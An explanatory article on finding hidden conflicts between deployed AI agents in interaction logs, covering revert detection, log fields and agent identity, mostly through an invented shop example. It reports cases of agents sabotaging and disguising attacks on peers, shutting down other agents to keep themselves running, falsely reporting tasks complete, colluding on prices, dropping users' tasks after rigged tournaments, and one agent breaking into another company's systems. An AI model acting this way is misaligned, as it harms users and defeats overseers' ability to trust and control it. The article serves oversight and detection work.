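# Detecting hidden conflicts among deployed AI agents from interaction logs

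## What a hidden conflict between AI agents is

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works towards a given goal by taking actions such as editing files, calling other software, placing orders and changing settings. Many organisations now run several of these agents at once, often on the same systems. A hidden conflict is a lasting pattern, unnoticed by anyone responsible, in which one agent's actions set back another agent's assigned task. Each agent may be following its instructions exactly, so people need to look for the conflict in the record of what the agents did.

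The operator is the person or organisation that holds the logs and runs either a group of agents or the platform they act on. An owner is the person or team an agent works for. A small firm may be both operator and owner, while a marketplace may host the agents of thousands of owners who don't know each other. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes an agent as something that pursues goals an owner has delegated to it. The paper adds that an agent that only observes and reports can enter a conflict only through the agents that act on its reports.

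A shared object is anything two agents can both read or change, such as a file, a setting, a lock, a queue or a price listing. According to *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), any cache, scratch directory or memory service that agents share works as a communication channel, whether or not anyone designed it as one. In one of the paper's test worlds, four agents sharing a scratch store found and used each other's results within 20 steps. An interaction log is a time-ordered record of which agent did what to which object, and the result.

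A hypothetical online shop uses six agents. Scaler has to keep the pages fast, so it adds servers when pages slow down. Saver has to keep the hosting bill low, so it removes idle servers. Report compiles the sales figures and Backup copies the database, and each needs an exclusive lock on the database while it works, which makes other programs wait. The shop's owner also sells the same item through two storefronts. Price-A sets the price in one and Price-B in the other, and each is instructed to make its offer the cheapest on the market. A manager who read the six instructions one at a time would probably approve all of them.

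### Conflict by effect

One morning in the invented shop, Scaler raises the number of servers from 8 to 12 as visitors arrive. Twenty minutes later, Saver finds some of them idle and cuts the number back to 8. The pages slow down, Scaler goes back up to 12, and the cycle repeats until night. Each agent then files an accurate daily report, Scaler on the slowdowns it responded to and Saver on the idle servers it removed.

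Saver and Scaler are in conflict because each agent's actions set back the other's task, even though neither is hostile or needs any information about the other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which summarises a 2025 survey of the risks from groups of AI agents, instead sorts failures by goals: miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals, conflict is a failure to cooperate because goals differ, and collusion is cooperation that nobody else wants. That works well for a theorist, who can stipulate the goals, but not for an operator who has to work from a log. Scaler and Saver could be described as sharing a goal (a profitable shop) or as having different ones (speed and thrift), and an operator couldn't tell from the log which description is right. The operator could see from the log that Saver keeps cancelling Scaler's changes.

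Agents that share a single goal can also damage each other's work. Anthropic set a group of agents to work in parallel on getting the Linux kernel to compile. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote the others' changes. Anthropic's later and broader study, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), had groups of up to 80 agents build a game together. The groups of 80 running on two older Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 requests, respectively, to merge code into the common version. Few were merged. The requests often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

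Agents can cause subtler damage without editing the same lines of code. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) gives an example in which one agent writes a helper function, assuming that another function takes certain inputs, while a second agent changes those inputs in its own copy of the code. Each copy works on its own, but the program fails when the two are combined.

A conflict between agents is hidden when people don't know about it, even if the agents do. In *ClashBench* (2026), which tests agents that need a resource already in use, agents noticed the clash in 64.7% of default runs and often interfered anyway. A conflict mentioned only in a transcript that nobody reads is still hidden. Operators also can't rely on the summary an agent sends when it finishes. *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) describes several cases in which agents reported a task complete when the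 state of the system contradicted the report.

Ordinary software tools catch some conflicts between agents. For example, version control, which keeps successive versions of code, flags incompatible edits to the same lines. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists conflicts that such tools miss, including incompatible plans, stale memories, duplicated subtasks and differing interpretations of what the user wants. The orchestrator, the program that assigns work to a group of agents, may not notice them either. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) reports no known orchestrator that tracks conflicts across everything the agents read and write, which includes outside databases and services that other agents also use.

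### Three patterns to look for

Scaler and Saver are in a revert cycle. A revert returns a shared object to an earlier state, undoing another agent's change. Single reverts are common and mostly harmless, since undoing mistakes is routine. In a reciprocated revert, the agent whose change was undone responds by reverting the other agent's change to the same object. This is much more suspicious, and researchers have studied it at length among the bots that edit Wikipedia. Even so, the pattern must repeat to count as a conflict, since two agents that collide once and then stop have only had an accident.

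Report and Backup show resource contention, in which two agents need more of a limited or exclusive resource than exists. Suppose both start at midnight. Backup gets the lock, Report waits until its time limit runs out, and the sales figures arrive late or not at all. The signs of this conflict are waits, refusals and repeated attempts. A search for reverts would find nothing, because neither agent has undone anything. When Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth, and gave them no other means to coordinate, they sent it 30 automatic requests per second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

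Price-A and Price-B are undercutting each other: each repeatedly sets its offer just below the other's to take the sale or the slot. Price-A asks 20.00, Price-B asks 19.99, and Price-A drops to 19.98. Each change succeeds and both agents win sales, but the price falls towards cost. Each agent changes only its own listing, though it can read the other's. Both storefronts have the same owner, who earns less with each cut and gains only customers the other storefront would have served anyway.

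### What does not count

Calling something a conflict means claiming that an agent's task would have gone better if another agent had behaved differently or been absent. Some events look like conflicts in a log but don't meet this condition. Suppose the hosting company refuses Scaler's request for 12 servers because the shop has reached its quota, and Scaler repeats the request every minute. The log shows a long run of failed requests, but they would continue even if somebody switched Saver off, so the failure is Scaler's own. Or suppose that Backup moves Report's finished files to an archive every night, as planned. Another program keeps removing Report's files, but this sets back no task. A search that doesn't take the plan into account may well flag it anyway.

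Competition is harder to separate from hidden conflict, because it does harm someone. If Price-B belonged to a rival shop, the log would show the same sequence of prices, but the two owners would know they were competing, and buyers would benefit. A marketplace operator has no reason to stop that, and often has a good reason to allow it. Whether the sequence is healthy or wasteful therefore depends on who owns the agents, which the operator has to learn from outside the log.

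Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by colluding when they should compete. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents that had the same wholesale cost and were each meant to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched prices to the penny without any direct channel, by using the public board of listings. A log of that market would contain hardly any undercutting, which would be a bad sign for customers, and an operator who treats every price cut as a fault to remove could end up with a cartel. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that training agents to cooperate may make large-scale collusion more likely, while training them to compete may bring conflict and exploitation.

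### A classification from network management

The classification by Janz and colleagues draws on telecommunications engineers' years of experience with automatic functions that adjust the same radio equipment. It appears in an Internet-Draft, a working document for the bodies that develop the internet's technical standards. The draft (version 00, dated 10 June 2026) is informational, addressed to a research group, and not an agreed standard, but its five kinds of conflict are still a useful check on the three patterns. The last column of the table is an inference about logs and is not part of the draft.

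| Kind | What clashes | Example in the draft | Likely trace in an interaction log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | Two demands that no plan, allocation or order of execution can satisfy together | Throughput on a radio cell must stay below 5 Mbps and also above 8 Mbps | Direct if both agents change the same setting: it moves back and forth |
| Soft contradiction | Two demands that pull against each other, though both may be satisfiable | A floor on bandwidth and a ceiling on cost | Direct if the agents share a setting or a resource: reverts, waits, refusals |
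| Action and ordering conflict | Two actions on one object, with a result that depends on which comes first | The network equivalent of simultaneous changes to a database | Direct: two changes to one object close together |
| Impact-level conflict | Actions on different objects, where the side effects of one spoil the aim of the other | An antenna tilt improves coverage and a power-saving feature undoes the gain | No direct trace: only a decline in one agent's results |
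| Intent against non-intent | An agent's action and a standing policy, built-in rule or manual setting | An agent's new policy against a network controller's existing one | Direct, as a refusal or a setting that returns to its old value, but without a second agent |

In *Inter-Agent Conflict and Coordination*, their slides for the research group, Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026) put more weight on a further distinction. Some conflicts are visible to anyone who inspects the specifications and plans in advance, and others emerge only when the system tries to fulfil all its goals together. The slides class hard contradictions, ordering conflicts and clashes with standing rules as mostly visible in advance. Soft and impact-level conflicts tend to be emergent, and the slides describe these as the dominant cases in live operation.

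For someone reading logs after the event, the main distinction is whether two agents change the same object, not how directly their instructions contradict each other. Scaler and Saver resemble the draft's example of a soft contradiction, bandwidth against cost. Nobody could have been sure from their instructions alone that they would collide, but once they do, they leave many log entries for a single setting. Price-A and Price-B have instructions that contradict each other flatly, since two offers at different prices cannot both be the cheapest, but they never change the same object.

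Impact-level conflicts are the hard ones to detect. Suppose Backup's copying slows the database at noon, which slows the pages, and Scaler adds servers that don't help because the database is the problem. The logs would contain no revert, refused lock or shared setting to reveal the conflict. An operator would have to compare the timing of Backup's work with Scaler's results over many days, and would then have only a correlation.

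*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) lists recurring causes of conflict, including misaligned goals, competition for resources, bad timing, partial information and fragmented authority. The last two help explain why contradictions that would be obvious on paper survive into operation. Only someone who has both instructions can see that they contradict each other, and when two teams each write their own, there may be no such person.

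### Anthropic's experiment with incompatible tasks

An experiment published by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team on 13 August 2026 suggests that ordinary instructions are enough to set AI agents against each other. In each episode, the team started three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held an application's server code, written in Python. The team told each copy to migrate this code to a different language. At the start, no copy had any information that the others existed. The researchers watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model. A Korean news report by 송 (2026), *클로드 에이전트 3개 붙이자 자가복제 악성코드로 서로 공격*, names the six models as Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, which makes 720 episodes in all.

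With every model, the copies quickly treated the interference as deliberate, protected their own work and began to sabotage the others' work, and some disguised what they were doing. The episodes then diverged, and Anthropic sorted them by how they ended. In "force" episodes, one agent locked the others out. In "passivity" episodes, all but one gave up. In "truce" episodes, all the agents agreed to a resolution, such as by standing down. The remaining episodes never settled.

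The only exact share in Anthropic's text is for Mythos 5, where 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle, and the text gives no figure for passivity. *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post by Hyrax, a company that sells code-review software, reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60% of Opus 4.6 runs ended by force. Those figures deserve some caution because they do not appear in Anthropic's text. Most runs with the newer models, Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, settled within two hours, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens of episodes unresolved.

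The 98% is less reassuring than it looks. In some of the Mythos runs, one agent first won by force and only later reversed this and agreed to a truce. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the copies held a tournament to see which language gave the fastest application, and the losers dropped the migrations their users had asked for. One copy had picked criteria likely to favour its own language. After such a tournament, the log can show no further conflict even though two of the three users didn't get what they asked for. Many truces did include a request for a human to step in, which meant the conflict was no longer hidden, provided somebody read the request.

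The experiment is strong evidence that conflict needs neither an attacker nor a malicious instruction, because each of the three tasks is routine work for a software team. It is very weak evidence about how often such conflicts happen, since Anthropic chose tasks that could not all succeed and gave the agents wide powers over a shared machine. The conflicts it produced were also easy to notice, whereas Scaler and Saver could work against each other for months without causing anything a security team would call an incident.

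Anthropic writes that behaviour it had observed in real deployment inspired the test, but doesn't describe that behaviour. The company's *System Card* for Mythos 5, which covers the model's capabilities and risks, reports a similar case that may or may not be the same one. Some agents were solving mathematics problems, and a setup fault sometimes started them in the same working directory, with shared files and a shared limit on requests. Many of them shut down the agents they shared resources with and tried to keep themselves running.

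### Four terms for judging a search

Most pairs of agents in a large log are not in conflict, and when real conflicts are rare, even a careful method can produce mostly false alarms. The base rate is the share of examined pairs or events that are real conflicts. In the invented shop, the six agents form fifteen pairs and three of those are in conflict, so the base rate is 20%, which is unusually high. Precision is the share of alarms that are real conflicts, and recall is the share of real conflicts that raise an alarm. A null model is a version of the log in which possible interactions are scrambled, for instance by moving Saver's actions to random times. An operator can run the same search on it to see how many alarms occur by chance.

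## Preparing the logs

Many AI agent logs are designed to help programmers debug one agent at a time. Even a thorough log of this kind can be useless for finding conflicts between agents. Before searching for conflicts, an operator should check that each event includes enough information to connect it to other agents' events.

| Field | Example from the invented shop | What the operator loses without it |
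|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | Scaler, run 1182 | Who acted, and whether two copies of one agent were involved |
| Owner | Infrastructure team | Whether two agents work for rivals or for the same person |
| Task | Keep pages fast | Whether the action set back anybody's task |
| Object | Server count | Any link between two agents' actions |
| State before and after, or a hash | 8 → 12 | Reverts, and signs of changes by an actor missing from the log |
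| Operation | Set | The difference between reading, changing and locking |
| Time | 09:00:04 | The order of events |
| Result | Success | Refusals and time-outs, the main signs of resource contention |
| What the agent read first | Page speed at 08:59 | Whether the agent knew of the other's change |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a state. Equal states give equal hashes, and different states almost never do. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, used hashes of page versions to find reverts among the site's bots, which are automatic editing programs. Hashes save space and keep the content out of the log. But they don't show which of two prices is lower, so the shop has to store the prices themselves. And if a file includes the time of its last save, its hash will change with every save, so a search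 by hash will miss the reverts.

### What the agent read first

The hardest field to fill is what the agent had read before it acted, and when. It matters because, as *CoAgent* (2026) describes, a language-model agent that has read a value tends to keep treating it as current, even after another agent has changed it. Suppose Saver cuts the number of servers from 12 to 8. If it had just read the current load, its instructions conflict with Scaler's, and someone has to rewrite them. If it was relying on figures from before the morning rush, it may only need to check the load again before acting. A log that contains only changes would look the same in both cases.

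An agent can also cause a conflict without changing any data. In some test sessions in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent wrote a ticket, a second agent read it and passed on its decision, and the first agent then rewrote the ticket, so the second agent's decision was based on an outdated version. A standard database check missed the problem in 3% of sessions because it examines only write operations.

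It is difficult to reconstruct afterwards what each agent read. *S-Bus* (2026) presents a system that tries to do this, but in one workload it could observe only 26.1% of reads. Asking the agents is a poor substitute, because they overclaimed at a rate of 32% according to a language model judge and 49% according to human judges.

Logging version numbers takes fewer resources. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* proposes a system in which every file has a counter that goes up with each change. An agent receives the current number when it reads the file and has to declare the number it expects when it writes. If another agent has changed the file in between, the system rejects the write. An operator who logs both numbers knows which version each change was based on. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) lists several such checks that common services already support, including the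 web's If-Match condition and the resource versions in Kubernetes, a system for managing servers.

### Eight events, grouped two ways

The following table shows eight events from one day in the invented shop, sorted by agent. The shop owns all six agents.

| Agent | Time | Object | Change | Result | Read first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 00:00 | Database lock | Free → held | Success | Lock free |
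| Price-A | 10:05 | Listing A | 20.00 → 19.98 | Success | Listing B at 19.99 |
| Price-B | 10:00 | Listing B | 20.05 → 19.99 | Success | Listing A at 20.00 |
| Report | 00:01 | Database lock | None | Timed out at 00:31 | Lock held |
| Saver | 09:20 | Server count | 12 → 8 | Success | Four servers idle |
| Saver | 10:00 | Server count | 12 → 8 | Success | Four servers idle |
| Scaler | 09:00 | Server count | 8 → 12 | Success | Pages slow |
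| Scaler | 09:40 | Server count | 8 → 12 | Success | Pages slow |

A reviewer who checks the agents one at a time sees seven successes and a time-out. But in Scaler's two rows, the first change ends at 12 and the second starts from 8, so something else must have changed the count in between. If the log didn't record the state before each change, it would only show that Scaler set the count to 12 twice, which looks like a harmless retry.

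Here are the same events sorted by object:

| Object | Events in order |
|---|---|
| Database lock | 00:00 Backup takes it; 00:01 Report asks for it and times out at 00:31 |
| Server count | 09:00 Scaler 8 → 12; 09:20 Saver 12 → 8; 09:40 Scaler 8 → 12; 10:00 Saver 12 → 8 |
| Listing A | 10:05 Price-A 20.00 → 19.98 |
| Listing B | 10:00 Price-B 20.05 → 19.99 |

The conflict over the servers is now obvious, and so is the reason Report timed out. One morning of logs doesn't establish a lasting pattern, but the operator knows where to look next. The two price agents still appear unrelated. To connect them, the operator has to know that both listings sell the same item, or notice that each agent read the other's price before acting.

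Process mining, which uses event records to reconstruct how work proceeds, has a format for this kind of data. Traditional event logs assign every event to exactly one case, such as one customer's order. *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification* (Berti, Koren and colleagues, 2023) instead lets an event refer to any number of objects and labels each link with the object's role. The shop could record that Price-A's event *changed* listing A and *read* listing B. The format also stores relations between objects, so both listings can be linked to the item being sold. An agent can also be recorded as an object.

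If an event touches three objects, simply regrouping the log by object copies that event three times. *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (2026) describes this duplication and the opposite fault, mixing unrelated behaviour into one sequence. Each event needs its own identifier so that the operator counts it only once. *Object-Centric Event Logs* (2024) recommends linking every change of value to the event that caused it, because a timestamp is ambiguous when two events happen at the same moment.

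Objects also need consistent names. Scaler might change the server count through the hosting company's interface while Saver changes it in a configuration file, and the count would then appear in the logs as two different objects. Somebody has to keep a list of such aliases.

### Establishing who acted

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for unique, verifiable identifiers that establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Current practice seems to fall well short of this. In a survey reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents, 31% let agents work under human users' identities, and 68% could not clearly distinguish agent activity from human activity. The exact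 percentages don't deserve much weight, because only 228 people answered and a company that sells identity management for agents paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

Shared credentials can hide a conflict in the log. If Scaler and Saver both log in as "ops", their four changes appear under one account, and a search for reverts between different agents will miss them. In old logs, the operator may be able to tell the two agents apart by other recorded details. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests using access tokens and keys to help attribute actions, and warns that IP addresses are less reliable because they can change and several users can share one.

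The model's name is not enough either. A fingerprint of the model can group agents that run the same release, but it can't tell instances apart, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out. In Anthropic's experiment with incompatible tasks, three copies of the same model sabotaged one another, and a log that recorded only the model's name would have shown them as a single actor. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) defines an instance as a running copy of an agent's software and model together with its own state, memory and history. The framework gives every instance its own identifier, even one that runs for only seconds. A sub-agent, which another agent starts to do part of its work, also gets its own identifier and a verifiable link to its parent.

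Identifiers can also be too specific. If Scaler gets a new identifier for every run, a month-long conflict with Saver appears in the logs as hundreds of pairs that each interacted once, which hides the repetition. The operator should record both the instance and the lasting agent it belongs to. A sub-agent's actions are normally attributed to its parent, but the operator should also record which sub-agent acted, because two sub-agents of the same parent may undo each other's work.

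There is no settled standard for any of this. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) still ask which metadata an agent's identity needs and whether that identity should be fixed or last only for a task. They list existing standards that might work, such as SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and SCIM, which creates and revokes accounts across systems. The proposed project would start with agents inside firms and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later, so a marketplace can expect little help from it soon. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses.

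### The search for Wikipedia's bots

Logs can include bots that have since stopped running, which can be hard to identify. Geiger and Halfaker had this problem when they tried to list the bots that had edited Wikipedia. The site's software flags bot accounts, but accounts often lose the flag once the bot stops working, and the software kept no history of removals before November 2011. They combined current flags with the logged removals in seven language editions and found 2,529 bot accounts.

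Some bots had never been flagged, because a flag hides a bot's edits from the default list of recent changes and the groups that approve bots sometimes prefer to keep those edits visible. The researchers therefore also used categories of bot accounts that editors maintain by hand. These categories exist in 154 language editions and added 3,993 accounts, for a total of 6,522.

The flags came from seven editions and the categories from 154, so many of the extra accounts may have worked only in the other editions. The flags therefore did not necessarily miss 61% of the bots. But the official register was certainly incomplete, and guessing from names would not have fixed it. An earlier study had searched for usernames containing "bot", consulted a status page and checked the accounts by hand, a method that could miss a bot called ArticleGrinder. Geiger and Halfaker kept a revert for analysis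 only if both accounts were on the list, so each missing bot removed all of its disputes from the data. However, most of the reverts they did find were routine work.

A firm can avoid this problem by keeping a dated register of its agents, with their owners, parents and credentials, and never deleting a row. It should still compare the register with billing records, issued credentials and teams' own lists to find any agents it missed. TechIntelPro's *Cloud Security Alliance Survey* (2026) reports that 82% of organisations have unknown agents on their systems, and that many agents keep their credentials long after their intended use ends.

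### What trace standards record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include fields for an agent's identifier, name, version and conversation, but not for its owner. An application should fill in these fields when it has the values.

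Agents change things through tool calls, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a format for recording these calls. The operation name is the only field that is always required. The call's arguments and result may be sensitive, so the software records them only if someone enables it.

Neither format has a field for the changed object or for its state before and after. The closest field identifies a data source, such as a database or document collection that an agent draws information from, but it identifies the whole source, not the record that changed. By default, the shop's log might show that Scaler called a tool named "set_servers" at 09:00. With arguments switched on, the log would also include the new number, 12, but not the old one. The shop would have to add its own fields or get the earlier state from the hosting company.

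These conventions may still change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they were still marked as in development and had no official release by 21 August.

*Agent Trace*, an open format for recording which lines of code an AI wrote, does identify the changed object, but only in code. A sample record in Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* contains the time, the revision, the file path, the line range, the model and a link to the conversation. The link can help distinguish two instances of the same model. But each record represents one edit, so a failed attempt to edit a file would leave no record.

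Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works and found that few formats cover changes to outside systems together with an agent's tool calls, memory and messages. They also found that whoever runs an agent could typically edit, cut or reorder its trace afterwards. Both findings are reasons to start with the records of the database, hosting service or version-control system that holds the shared object. Those records can cover every agent that touches the object, including unregistered agents. The agents' own logs can then show what task each agent was given and what it read.

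### Order, gaps and duplicates

Merging logs from several machines can put events in the wrong order. If Report's clock runs two minutes slow, its request for the lock will appear to come before Backup's. The most reliable order comes from the system that holds the object, which can timestamp every request with one clock or number every change. Matching the state before each change to the state after the previous one is less reliable. Scaler's two changes both go from 8 to 12, so nobody could tell from the values alone which came first.

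Records also need fields that the operator can use to join them. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a common identifier for every investigation that several agents share. This suits agents with a common assignment, but agents in a hidden conflict often don't have one. Scaler and Saver have only the server count in common, so the operator has to join their records by object and time.

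To save money, many systems keep only a random share of their records, but this can lose a larger share of conflicts than of records. If the shop keeps each event independently with a probability of one in ten, it keeps both halves of a given revert one time in a hundred, and all four changes to the server count one time in ten thousand. It would do much better to pick a tenth of its objects at random and keep every event on those. The fields OpenTelemetry lists as important for sampling decisions include the operation, model and server address but not the object, so the shop would have to set this up itself.

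Retries cause the opposite problem, because a program that gets no answer may send the same request again, and the log then contains two actions where the agent intended one. Many services accept an idempotency key, a label that stays the same across retries so that the service can recognise them. The operator can merge rows with the same key and keep the number of attempts as possible evidence of contention. Merging rows merely because they look alike risks deleting separate actions. For example, a rule that combined identical changes by one agent within an hour would delete half of the record of the conflict between Scaler and Saver.

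How long to keep the records depends on how often a conflict repeats. If two agents collide at the end of each month, a 90-day log will record three collisions. Compact records take up fairly little space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of 512 bytes per event and a thousand events per run, which comes to half a megabyte per run, or half a terabyte a day for a million daily runs. Full transcripts take more space and can contain customers' data and passwords. An operator can delete the transcripts early and keep the nine fields for longer, provided those fields contain nothing sensitive.

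### What different operators hold

| Operator | Usually holds | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Single firm | Its agents' instructions, owners and tasks; logs of its own systems | Events inside outside services; other firms' agents |
| Hosting platform | Operations, refusals and resource use, by customer account | The agents' tasks; which agent acted within an account |
| Marketplace | Listings, price changes and sales, by seller account | Sellers' costs and instructions; whether two sellers have the same owner |

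The invented shop is in the best position because it can look up all six sets of instructions. Its hosting company can see the server count rise and fall, but the customer may have planned that. A marketplace that hosts both storefronts records every price cut but may still mistake the two for competitors.

Sometimes another company has the missing information. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this for agents that use a vendor's model over the internet. The service where an agent acts can see its actions, and the vendor can see the model calls and the account behind them, but neither can link the actions to the account alone. In 2026, an agent from an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face reconstructed the intruder's actions while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its evaluation. The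 source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

Chocron and colleagues propose placing a distinctive string, such as an invented reference code, where the agent will read it, then asking the vendor to search its logs for that string within a short period. A marketplace could use this method to trace two pricing agents to one account. The method requires the vendor's cooperation and doesn't work for agents whose owners run the model on their own machines.

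## Finding agents that undo each other's changes

A program can find reverts using only the successive states of each shared object and the agent behind each change, without knowing what the agents were trying to do. Deciding whether the reverts amount to a conflict is much harder. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, searched Wikipedia's history for bots that revert each other and interpreted the results as conflict. Geiger and Halfaker repeated the search with nearly the same method and concluded that at least 96% of the reverts were not conflict.

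### The search, step by step

The operator runs the same six steps on every shared object:

1. Put the object's states in order of time, starting with the state before the first recorded change, and hash each one.
2. For each change, find the most recent earlier state with the same hash. If there is one, and the object was in some other state in between, the change is a revert.
3. Record the agent that made this change as the reverting agent, and the agent whose change it undid as the reverted agent. If they are the same agent, discard the revert.
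4. Work out the time to revert, which runs from the undone change to the revert.
5. Count the reverts for each pair of agents on each object, keeping the two directions apart.
6. Flag every revert that the reverted agent answered by reverting back on the same object.

In the invented shop, the server count goes 8, 12, 8, 12, 8:

| Time | Agent | New count | Last earlier match | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
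| Start | None | 8 | None | Starting state |
| 09:00 | Scaler | 12 | None | New state |
| 09:20 | Saver | 8 | Start | Saver reverts Scaler after 20 minutes |
| 09:40 | Scaler | 12 | 09:00 | Scaler reverts Saver after 20 minutes |
| 10:00 | Saver | 8 | 09:20 | Saver reverts Scaler after 20 minutes |

The four changes contain three reverts, two by Saver and one by Scaler. Scaler undid the 09:20 revert and Saver undid the 09:40 one, so the search flags both. It does not flag the 10:00 revert because no agent has undone it yet. If the log had left out the starting count, the search would have missed the 09:20 revert. The program only has to store when each hash last occurred, so it can process even a very large log in one pass.

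Step 3 gets harder when a revert undoes several changes at once. Suppose Scaler raises the count from 8 to 12, another agent raises it to 14, and Saver puts it back to 8. Tsvetkova and colleagues would name Scaler as the reverted agent, because they chose the author of the earliest undone change. Geiger and Halfaker kept the undone change closest to the revert, so they would name the other agent.

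This choice often matters. Newcomb and Mangane, in *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, examined edits to English Wikipedia from January 2019 and found that 71% of reverts undid more than one edit. When people reverted AnomieBOT's edits to articles, they also removed a human's edit in 93% of cases. Typically, the bot had tidied the references in a contribution that someone then removed. An operator can record every undone change, but should treat a revert that undid only one agent's work as better evidence of a conflict between that pair.

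Discarding self-reverts removes a lot of noise. In the same data, only AvicBot reverted AvicBot's edits, as it refreshed its lists of pages. Tsvetkova and colleagues also merged all bots with the same owner, since these were usually successive versions of one bot. That step may not suit an operator. The shop owns all six of its agents, so merging them would leave no conflicts to find.

The search works best if it leaves out objects that are meant to return to earlier states, such as a lock that is repeatedly taken and released or a queue that fills and empties. For example, Geiger and Halfaker found 54,946 reverts between bots on a single Wikipedia page where some bots ask administrators to deal with vandals and others delete each request once an administrator has decided.

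The search can also report false conflicts when the value is a number. A server count with a dozen plausible values constantly returns to an earlier one by accident, which a long text almost never does. If Scaler adds four servers in the morning and Saver removes them at midnight, after the visitors have gone, the search reports a revert although both agents did the right thing. A gap of fifteen hours instead of twenty minutes suggests that the agents were not in conflict, but the load that Saver read before acting is better evidence.

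### Undoing without an exact match

Suppose Scaler changes three settings in a configuration file, and Saver then restores one of them and edits an unrelated line. The file has never been in this state, so its hash matches no earlier version, even though Saver has undone a third of Scaler's change. Geiger and Halfaker acknowledge that their search, which looks only for exact matches, could have missed conflicts involving partial reverts like this one.

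The simplest remedy is to hash smaller pieces. If the operator hashes each setting separately, Saver's partial revert of the file becomes an exact revert of one setting. For code and documents, the pieces can be lines. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tracks each line an agent adds, by its file and exact text, to see how much of the work survives another agent's turn. The share undone is the number of undone lines divided by the number the earlier agent changed. This method can't distinguish deleting a line from rewording it, so someone still has to look at the edits.

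Numeric settings can go back and forth without repeating a value. Suppose the server count goes 8, 12, 9, 13, 7, with Scaler making the rises and Saver the cuts. A search by hash finds no reverts, so the operator should instead compare each change (+4, −3, +4, −6) with the one before. When two different agents move the setting in opposite directions, the share undone is the size of the later change divided by the size of the earlier one, capped at 1. Saver's first cut undoes three quarters of Scaler's rise, and each of the next two changes undoes all of the one before it. If an agent makes several changes in a row, the operator should add them up before comparing.

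A second measure is the ratio of net movement to total movement. Here the agents moved the count by 17 in total and left it 1 lower than it started, so the ratio is about 0.06. A ratio near zero means a lot of activity with almost no lasting effect. It doesn't prove a conflict, since demand may have risen and fallen just as often, and a single badly tuned agent can swing a setting back and forth. The operator should set a minimum size below which changes don't count.

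A search for reciprocated reverts can miss cycles of three or more agents. Suppose the shop adds an agent called Planner, which sets the count to a forecast of 10. Scaler sets 12, Planner sets 10, Saver sets 8, and the cycle repeats. If the operator records only the agent that made the earliest undone change, the records show Saver reverting Scaler, Scaler reverting Planner and Planner reverting Saver, so no agent reverts the one that reverted it.

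One solution is to draw an arrow from each reverting agent to the agent it reverted and look for loops. Standard software does this by finding strongly connected components, which are groups where following the arrows can lead from any member to any other. Recording every undone change also works in this example, because each agent is then shown to have reverted both of the others.

Sometimes one agent undoes a change on another agent's behalf. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (Yasseri, 2024) describes this among Wikipedia's human editors, where one editor reverts another and a third, typically much more experienced, reverts the first. A company's agent that restores approved settings might do the same. If it kept undoing Saver's cuts, the search would flag Saver and the restoring agent, even though Saver was setting back Scaler's task.

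### The case for conflict on Wikipedia

Tsvetkova and colleagues collected the edits in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010 and identified 1,549 bots. Earlier research on human editors had linked systematic reverts to disputes, and the team interpreted bots' systematic reverts the same way.

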